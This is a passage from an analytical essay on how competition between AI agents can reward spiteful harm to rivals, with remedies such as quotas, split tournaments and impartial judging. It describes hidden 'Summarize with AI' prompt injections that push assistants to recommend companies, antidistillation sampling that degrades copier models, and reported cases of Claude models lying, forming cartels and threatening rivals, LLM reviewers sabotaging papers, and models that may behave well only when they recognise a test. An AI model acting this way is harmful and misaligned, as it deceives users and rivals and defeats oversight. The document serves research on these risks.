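When only one brand made the claim, its expected share of recommendations was 80.2%. When two more brands copied it, the claim no longer set the first brand apart, and that brand's expected share fell to about 15%. Once all nine brands made the claim, the models mostly went back to recommending the brand they recognised. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) likewise cites evidence that rewriting a page helps less when competitors rewrite theirs in the same way, and proposes choosing a strategy based on what competitors have done.

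Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma and stress that brands that did not make the claim received no recommendations. But the invented brands had received none before anyone made the claim, so those that did not make it lost nothing. When nine brands all made it, they finished slightly ahead of where they started. The products that Nestaas and colleagues tested are a better example of the dilemma, because all of them received fewer recommendations than they would have without any manipulation of the model.

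Companies already try to influence AI recommendations, though the reported examples promote the company rather than attack its rivals. Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found instructions hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking a button sent the visitor's AI assistant a request to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Whenever this worked, the company's rivals would lose some recommendations, but the loss would be spread among all of them.

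Defences have improved too. Nimase and colleagues found that a language model judge could distinguish the output of every effective method in their comparison from ordinary text. *SCI-Defense* argues against rewriting every listing to remove persuasive language, because this alters honest listings and does not identify the manipulated one. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* proposes ranking suspicious pages lower and then limiting how the model uses any that remain, while keeping evidence from honest pages. A defence that identifies the responsible page also makes attacks on rivals riskier, because a platform can then penalise the seller.

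### Accidental contamination of training data

Developers collect much of their training data from the web, which now includes text written by models. If one model writes false statements that end up online, another company's next model may learn them. This can happen without an attacker, and the model that wrote the statements may no longer be in use by the time they affect anyone.

Faulty text in shared training data usually harms too many developers to improve the relative position of the one whose model wrote it. Suppose five developers, including that one, train on the same faulty text, and each of their next models loses 3 points on a test. Their relative positions do not change, and any effort that went into writing the text is wasted. If the developer whose model wrote the text could recognise and remove it, its next model would avoid the loss and gain 3 points relative to the other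 four. Even then, selection would favour writing faulty text only if the next model inherited that behaviour.

### Outputs that are hard to copy

Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. It is a cheap way to copy the abilities of the original model, the *teacher*, especially when the teacher's outputs include step-by-step reasoning. Good outputs therefore tend to help a rival that copies them. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) notes that companies often respond to distillation by hiding the teacher's reasoning or showing only a summary, which withholds help from rivals but doesn't make the rivals' models worse.

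Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, went further by changing the reasoning so that training on it would tend to make a copying model, the *student*, worse at a chosen task such as mathematics. A language model writes by repeatedly assigning probabilities to possible next tokens and choosing one. Their method raises the probability of tokens that would tend to harm the student's performance on that task if it trained on them.

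The teacher's owner doesn't know which student will copy it, so the method uses a small stand-in called a *proxy*. Savani and colleagues first calculate which change to the proxy's parameters would most quickly worsen its performance on the task. They then make a second copy of the proxy and shift its parameters slightly in that direction. If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the original proxy does, training on that token would tend to push a student in the same direction. The measure of damage for each token is

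Δ = (log-probability under the worsened copy − log-probability under the original) / ε

where ε is the size of the shift. The teacher then chooses each token with a probability proportional to

exp(log-probability under the teacher / τ + λΔ)

Here τ controls how random the teacher's choices are, and λ controls how much weight the damage gets. For example, suppose τ is 1 and the teacher would normally choose between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.7 for the second, the second token's probability rises from 40% to about 57%.

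In the experiments, a student trained on these outputs became less accurate than it was before distillation, while the teacher still answered 70% of the problems correctly. Savani and colleagues could do the same damage by making the teacher's choices more random, but the teacher's accuracy then fell to 20%. The teacher and the proxy used to plan the damage were Qwen models and the student was a Llama model, so the damage carried over to a different kind of model.

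The method is worse for its owner than the teacher's accuracy suggests. At stronger settings, the published examples contain repeated words, unrelated topics and sudden changes of language, even where the final answer is right. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that such reasoning is less useful to paying customers and that tests of these defences should measure the quality of the reasoning as well as accuracy.

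The harm to the student may also be easy to avoid. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that a copier can filter out incoherent reasoning, or use a small model to flag it, and proposes damage that is harder to detect. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that such defences fail when the copier further trains its model with reinforcement learning. The owner would then have made its own product worse with little lasting effect on the rival.

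Antidistillation sampling can be spiteful in the payoff sense if the owner never recovers its loss by keeping customers who would otherwise have switched to the copy. Suppose it lowers the teacher's score by 5 points and a student's by 20. The teacher gains 15 points relative to that student. But relative to the average of ten rivals, only one of which copies it, the teacher ends up 3 points worse off, because the student's loss lowers that average by only 2 points. The method affects only rivals that train on the teacher's outputs, but its owner cannot target one copier and spare another.

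As with vote rigging, the developer rather than the model causes this harm, because the change is in the software that picks the tokens. The model itself would cause the harm if it learned to spoil its own reasoning. Its users would notice the poorer reasoning at once, but the damage to another company's model would appear months later. Training that scores each answer soon after the model writes it would therefore penalise the spoiled reasoning and not reward the rival's loss.

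## Testing a deployment for channels and closing them

Whether the channel is a shared folder, a price or a web page, an investigator can look for it with the same four steps:

1. Identify what selection keeps or copies, and who does the selecting.
2. List the agents whose results the selector compares.
3. Replace one agent's policy while holding the others fixed, and measure how the other agents' payoffs change.
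4. Check whether the benefit returns to the policy that caused the change.

The first two steps establish the comparison weight k, and the third measures the reach h. The fourth step is needed because harm spreads only if selection copies whatever produced it.

### Finding the selector

A deployment can have several selectors. The training program, the developer and the customers each compare a different set of agents, so k can be 1 for one selector and 0 for another.

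Claude models lied to rivals and formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, although nobody had selected them on their Arena results. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed the conduct to business-specific training and to training that made Claude resistant to exploitation by other agents, and left both out for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 still threatened rivals over prices, so Anderson's claim that the conduct disappeared is too strong. The example still suggests that the selector to examine was the training program, though an evaluator could easily have looked at the Arena instead.

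### A worked example

Suppose one owner has three shops, run by models A, B and C. A's and B's shops are on the same street, and C's is in another town. A fourth agent, S, works for a different company and sells supplies to A and B. The owner will copy any model that earns more than the average of the other two, so A's k is ½ for B, ½ for C and 0 for S.

The investigator first runs a month with an ordinary profit-seeking model in A's shop, then repeats the month with model A.

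| Agent | Payoff beside the ordinary model | Payoff beside model A | h | k | k × h |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| B, same street | 100 | 80 | 20 | ½ | 10 |
| C, another town | 100 | 100 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| S, supplier | 60 | 45 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary model earned 100 in A's shop and model A earned 94, so the cost c is 6. The harm to B is worth 10 to model A, so it finishes 4 ahead of the average of B and C. Model A gains nothing from the supplier's loss of 15.

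The fourth step is to apply the owner's actual rule to these results. Under the rule above, the owner copies model A. If the owner kept only the top earner, C would win with 100, and the harm to B would have helped C, a bystander. If B's shop ran a copy of model A, the loss of 20 would fall on the same policy that caused it.

### What to put in the agent's place

The measured reach, h, depends on what replaces model A. If the investigator left A's shop empty, B might earn 150, and h would be 70. But 50 of that is the effect of having any competitor at all. Comparing model A with an ordinary shopkeeper excludes that effect.

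*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes another option, comparing what an agent did with the average of what its own policy would do. This works even in systems that break down when an agent is missing, but it would be a poor way to find habitual harm. If a model jams its neighbour's card terminal every day, the average includes the jamming, so the comparison would show no harm.

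The same paper shows that no single number can describe an agent's contribution when agents interact, because the contribution depends on which other agents are present. For example, Model A's bulk buying might hurt B only when a third shop buys from the same supplier. The investigator should therefore repeat the test with different sets of other agents present.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a collection of more than 50 multi-agent environments, already uses parts of this procedure. It places trained agents among unfamiliar ones and scores them mainly on their own average return. As a secondary measure, the paper suggests checking whether the trained agents lower the average return of the agents around them. An average can hide a large loss to one rival, so a test for channels has to record each agent's return separately.

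Softmax's *CoGames*, a set of cooperative games, ranks policies by "value over replacement policy", which is a team's score with the candidate policy minus the average score when only other policies play. A negative value means the candidate makes its teams worse. Softmax assigns policies to teams at random, which helps separate a policy's effect from the luck of which teammates it gets. This method resembles the third step, but it measures help to a team rather than harm to a rival.

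Luck also affects the measurement. If B's monthly profit varies with a standard deviation of 15 for reasons unrelated to its neighbour, the difference measured over four months of each version has a standard error of about 11, so a measured loss of 20 could be due to chance. With thirty-six months of each, the standard error falls to about 3.5.

A zero in the h column can mean either that no channel exists or that the model did not use one that does. To find out which, the investigator can rerun the test with a policy built to do as much damage as possible. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a similar exercise in which testers take the model's place and try to break out of its restrictions. Reading the system's design is no substitute, because a fault can create a channel that the design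 does not include, as happened when the Mythos 5 mathematics agents came to share a directory.

### Motive and adaptation

The replacement test detects reach but not motive. Model A might have cut its prices because it misjudged demand, to make B close, or because it valued B's loss for its own sake. Each would produce the same table. The cost of 6 doesn't identify the motive either, because misjudging demand can also lose money.

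Testing for motive requires a choice in which hurting the other agent serves no further purpose. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), eight language models chose among four ways of allocating points to themselves and a peer. They chose first with no information about competition, then after being told whether they were ahead or behind, and finally after being told the peer's choice. A model that accepts fewer points to hold back a peer, but only after being told it is behind, probably gives weight to the gap between their scores. The researchers assumed the peer's move instead of having another agent play. The choices are therefore weaker evidence of how a model would treat a real competitor, which would have something to lose.

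Holding the other policies fixed also hides what happens after rivals adapt. In the two-firm market, suppose the stubborn firm that always makes 6 units replaces an ordinary one. At first c is 4 and h is 8. Once the rival learns to cut its own output, the stubborn firm earns more than the firm it replaced, and c falls to −2. A test that ended before the rival adapted would show only costly harm and miss that the strategy becomes profitable.

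Some harm appears only over time. In the Arena, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on its wholesale supplies. Those supplies might have looked like help until the competitor had given up its other suppliers.

Adaptation can change whole populations as well. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and Leibo (2026) had language models write strategies for shared-resource games and translate them into code, which made it practical to run hundreds of agents. When agents copied strategies that earned more, selfish strategies came to dominate the larger groups, and everyone did badly. In an older experiment described by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-4 agents cooperated about 70% of the time at first and less in later generations, while Claude agents stayed at 80 to 90%. A test of only the first generation would not have shown most of that difference.

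A company can rarely run such a test on a real market, because it has no access to its competitors' agents. Reid and colleagues propose standing test environments where several organisations enter their agents over long periods. Without one, a company can imitate its competitors' agents, but the results then depend heavily on its guesses about those agents. Few developers publish even short tests. In August 2026, Anderson found that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards, apart from some basic ones in the card for Claude Opus 5.

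### Remedies that reduce reach

Costly harm helps an agent only while k × h, added up over its rivals, exceeds c. A remedy can lower either term.

| Remedy | Effect on h | Effect on k |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machines and files | Falls to 0 if the separation holds | None |
| Enforced quotas | Falls for the shared resource | None |
| Fixed pass mark | None | Falls to 0 |
| Smaller bonus for beating others | None | Falls |
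| Split tournament | None | Falls to 0 for every opponent an agent meets |
| Judges who never rank their own rivals | None | Falls to 0 for the agents they judge |

Lowering h works whatever the agent's reason for doing harm, while lowering k removes only the advantage of losing less than a rival. For example, a shop that wins customers with false reviews would keep posting them even if it were judged against a fixed pass mark, because the reviews raise its own profit.

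A quota reserves a share of capacity for each agent. If a machine accepts 100 jobs an hour and reserves 25 for each of four agents, an agent that doubles its requests takes nothing from the others. But quotas can leave capacity idle. If one agent needs 40 jobs an hour and the others need 10 each, the machine could serve all 70, but under the quota it serves only 55. The organiser could let agents buy one another's unused shares, although an auction would create a new channel, because a losing bidder can raise the price the winner pays.

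Reid and colleagues argue that the shared environment has to enforce such limits, because agents that hold back voluntarily lose out to agents that don't. They also suggest automatic slowdowns when total use passes a threshold, with the threshold kept secret so that agents cannot exploit it. An agent able to trigger a slowdown at a chosen moment could halt its rivals' work.

### Remedies that change the comparison

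A fixed pass mark sets k to zero, but it's harder to get right than a ranking. If demand falls and every shop earns 30 less, an owner who keeps only models earning above 95 may drop them all. A ranking would stay the same, because every shop's earnings fell by the same amount. If several models pass and the owner has room for only one, choosing the highest earner means comparing the models with each other again.

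It is uncertain how much scoring AI agents against a fixed mark would change their behaviour. Hammond and colleagues list as an open question whether agents rewarded on relative performance become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded on absolute performance. The main evidence so far comes from theory and from studies of bacteria and people.

Employers face the same problem. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that when workers' rewards depend on comparisons with one another, narrowing the spread of pay reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm. Suppose a scheme rewards each agent for its own payoff plus a bonus of b for every unit by which it beats its rival:

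reward = own payoff + b × (own payoff − rival's payoff)

An agent under this scheme can give up as much as k = b/(1 + b) units of its own payoff for each unit its rival loses. If jamming the rival's card terminal lowers the agent's own payoff by 10 and the rival's by 30, the agent gives up a third of a unit for each unit the rival loses. Jamming is therefore worthwhile when b = 1, where k is ½, but not when b = ¼, where k is 0.2.

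If the reward depends on rank alone, a smaller prize leaves k unchanged, because an agent can still trade its own losses for its rival's at the same rate. The smaller prize would then discourage only harm that has some downside outside the ranking, such as extra effort or the risk of getting caught. An owner could narrow the gap in rewards among AI agents by giving the runner-up nearly as many new shops as the winner.

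Flatter rewards also weaken the incentive to do good work. In the laboratory experiment in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a larger gap between the winner's and loser's wages led people to put in more effort, but also to sabotage one another more. They sabotaged less when the experimenters openly called it "sabotage". A developer could easily do the same by naming the behaviour in a prompt, though people's reaction to the word is weak evidence of how a language model would react.

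### The split tournament

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld proposes a way to keep both the interaction and the ranking. Most competitions between game-playing programs are round-robins, in which every entrant plays every other and one ranking covers them all. Oesterheld imagines a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players can occasionally take 100 points from an opponent, undetected and without losing any points themselves. In a round-robin, a player that wants to rank highly should always take the points, and should even give up a few of its own for the chance.

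In the split version, an organiser with 40 entrants assigns 20 at random to Group A and 20 to Group B. Every strategy plays every strategy in the other group and none in its own. The organiser adds up each strategy's own payoffs and ranks the two groups separately, so each group has its own winner.

An entrant can still take 100 points from an opponent, so h is unchanged. But the opponent's loss cannot improve the entrant's position in its own group, so k is 0. For the 19 others in the entrant's group, k is positive, but the entrant never meets them.

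The organiser also has to reset every strategy between matches. Otherwise an entrant could teach an opponent to distrust everybody, which would hurt the entrant's group rivals when they met that opponent later. Entries that share a policy or an owner should go into the same group. If a company had one entry in each group, one could sacrifice its own payoff to harm the other's rivals.

The split reduces the information about each strategy. In a round-robin, each of the 40 strategies would face 39 opponents, but with two equal groups it faces only the 20 in the other group. Oesterheld's post gives this number as 19, which is the number of rivals within a strategy's own group. If luck in the draw of opponents is the main source of error, the error in a strategy's average score grows by about 40%. Repeating matches would not help, because each strategy would still face only 20 opponents. The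 loss matters most in small competitions, where an ordinary ranking also rewards spite most.

The other weakness is that outsiders may combine the rankings. They could declare the higher-scoring of the two winners the real champion, or rerun published strategies as a round-robin. If a high place in the combined ranking brings prestige, every opponent is a rival again. With few entrants, the two groups' scores are not comparable because the groups faced different opponents. As the groups grow, the comparison becomes fairer and therefore more tempting to make.

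Oesterheld considers limiting the results that the organiser publishes. The organiser could report only how far each strategy finished behind its group's winner. But if the same simple strategy appeared in both groups, an outsider could use it to compare scores across the groups. Publishing only each group's ranking would prevent this, but it would hide how close the runner-up came and could encourage risky strategies, since a narrow second place would earn less credit. The problem is probably worse for commercial models, because customers compare them whatever an organiser publishes.

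Oesterheld also guesses that spite has mattered little in past prisoner's dilemma tournaments, because those games offer few ways to hurt an opponent while losing little oneself. The split is more useful in richer environments, which offer more of them.

### Judges who compete with the candidates

Peer review raises the same difficulty when reviewers have their own papers under consideration. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys rules for choosing winners when the competitors are also the judges. Suppose Ann nominates Ben and Cal for a prize, Ben nominates Cal, and Cal thinks Ben deserves it. If Cal nominates Ben, the two tie with two nominations each, but if Cal nominates nobody, Cal wins. The survey cites evidence that people behave this way. For example, employees competing for promotion gave their coworkers lower grades.

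*Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) calls a selection rule *impartial* if an agent's chance of selection does not depend on the scores it gives to others. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) describes partitioning the agents as a popular way to achieve this. Judges in one group score only candidates in another, and each group's winners come from comparisons within that group. A model therefore never scores the candidates it competes with, so it cannot protect its own position by moving a rival from second place to tenth.

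Impartial rules can pick worse winners. If the two best candidates are in the same group and each group gets one prize, one of them loses. Olckers and Walsh report that an impartial rule that must award a fixed number of prizes may choose someone nobody nominated. Rules do better if they can leave a prize unawarded or add an extra one, and usually if they include some randomness. The alternatives to impartial rules are to audit the judges or to reward accurate reports.

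Impartiality also does not stop judges from helping their allies. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulated fifty language-model agents writing and reviewing papers over ten rounds, with ten of the agents divided into two rings of five. When given the option to sabotage a rival's paper, ring members running a DeepSeek model took it 75% and 80% of the time in two versions of the simulation, compared with 12% and 20% for other reviewers. Because the simulation offered sabotage as an explicit option, these rates are weak evidence of how often models would think of it themselves. But a ring gains when any member's competitor fails, even if the reviewer's own paper is safe. Copies of one model could form such a ring, so an organiser should not let a judge review the competitors of any agent that shares its policy.

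Removing competitors from the judging panel altogether might do more harm than good. When Ma and colleagues let debating models judge one another's proposals, they saw signs of strategic voting, including deliberately negative reviews of opponents. But the combined votes still mostly matched the quality of the answers, and the models competed less aggressively than they did without peer judges.

### What closing a channel loses

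Closing a channel can hurt customers. In the two-firm market, competition keeps the price at 4. If the owner moved each firm to a separate market of the same size, neither could harm the other out of spite, but each would charge the monopoly price of 6, so customers would pay 50% more.

Isolation also prevents cooperation, though the loss varies with the task. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, according to Anderson, agents that shared a forum found about as many flaws as agents working alone, after adjusting for how much text each group processed, so separating them would have made little difference. Anderson expects cooperation to matter more when success depends on combining discoveries from different parts of a system. Restricting what each agent can do involves a similar tradeoff. Reid and colleagues recommend narrow goals and limited tools for straightforward jobs such as answering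 customers' questions, but accept that these restrictions make an agent far less useful as a general assistant.

A developer who closes every channel also learns nothing about how a model behaves when it has one. Opus 5's broken truces could not have appeared in the test where it ran a vending machine alone. The developer can still get this information by opening the channel only in tests whose scores do not affect training or release, which leaves h in place and sets k to zero. But if the developer rejects models for harming others in such a test, the test would also select for models that treat others well and for models that recognise the test and behave well only there.

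### Permeability between markets

A developer can separate agents on its own machines, but nobody controls all the markets in which agents trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents deal with one another. The paper defines the *permeability* of a sandbox economy as the extent to which it and the outside economy can influence each other.

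Permeability and reach both concern whether an action in one place changes results in another. But permeability describes effects across a boundary between economies, in both directions and whether helpful or harmful, without identifying who gains or loses. Vending-Bench Arena is nearly impermeable because its simulated sales affect no real shop, yet one model's price cut there can take most of another's customers. An agent in a very permeable market may still be too small to affect any particular competitor outside it.

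To measure reach between two markets, an investigator would have to run the replacement test across the boundary, changing a policy in one market and recording the payoffs of particular agents in the other. Permeability is more useful for anticipating effects too widespread to record agent by agent, such as a crash that spreads from trading agents to ordinary businesses. It also affects the dilution that Ireland found among firms in separate markets. When a boundary opens, more of an agent's competitors come within reach, and harm that lowers the agent's own payoff can become worthwhile.

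Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate currency for agents as a partial barrier, but they also say that a fully impermeable sandbox "would be useless" because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. A company can give its own agents separate machines without asking anyone, but to seal off a market that thousands of other companies' agents use, it needs those companies to agree.
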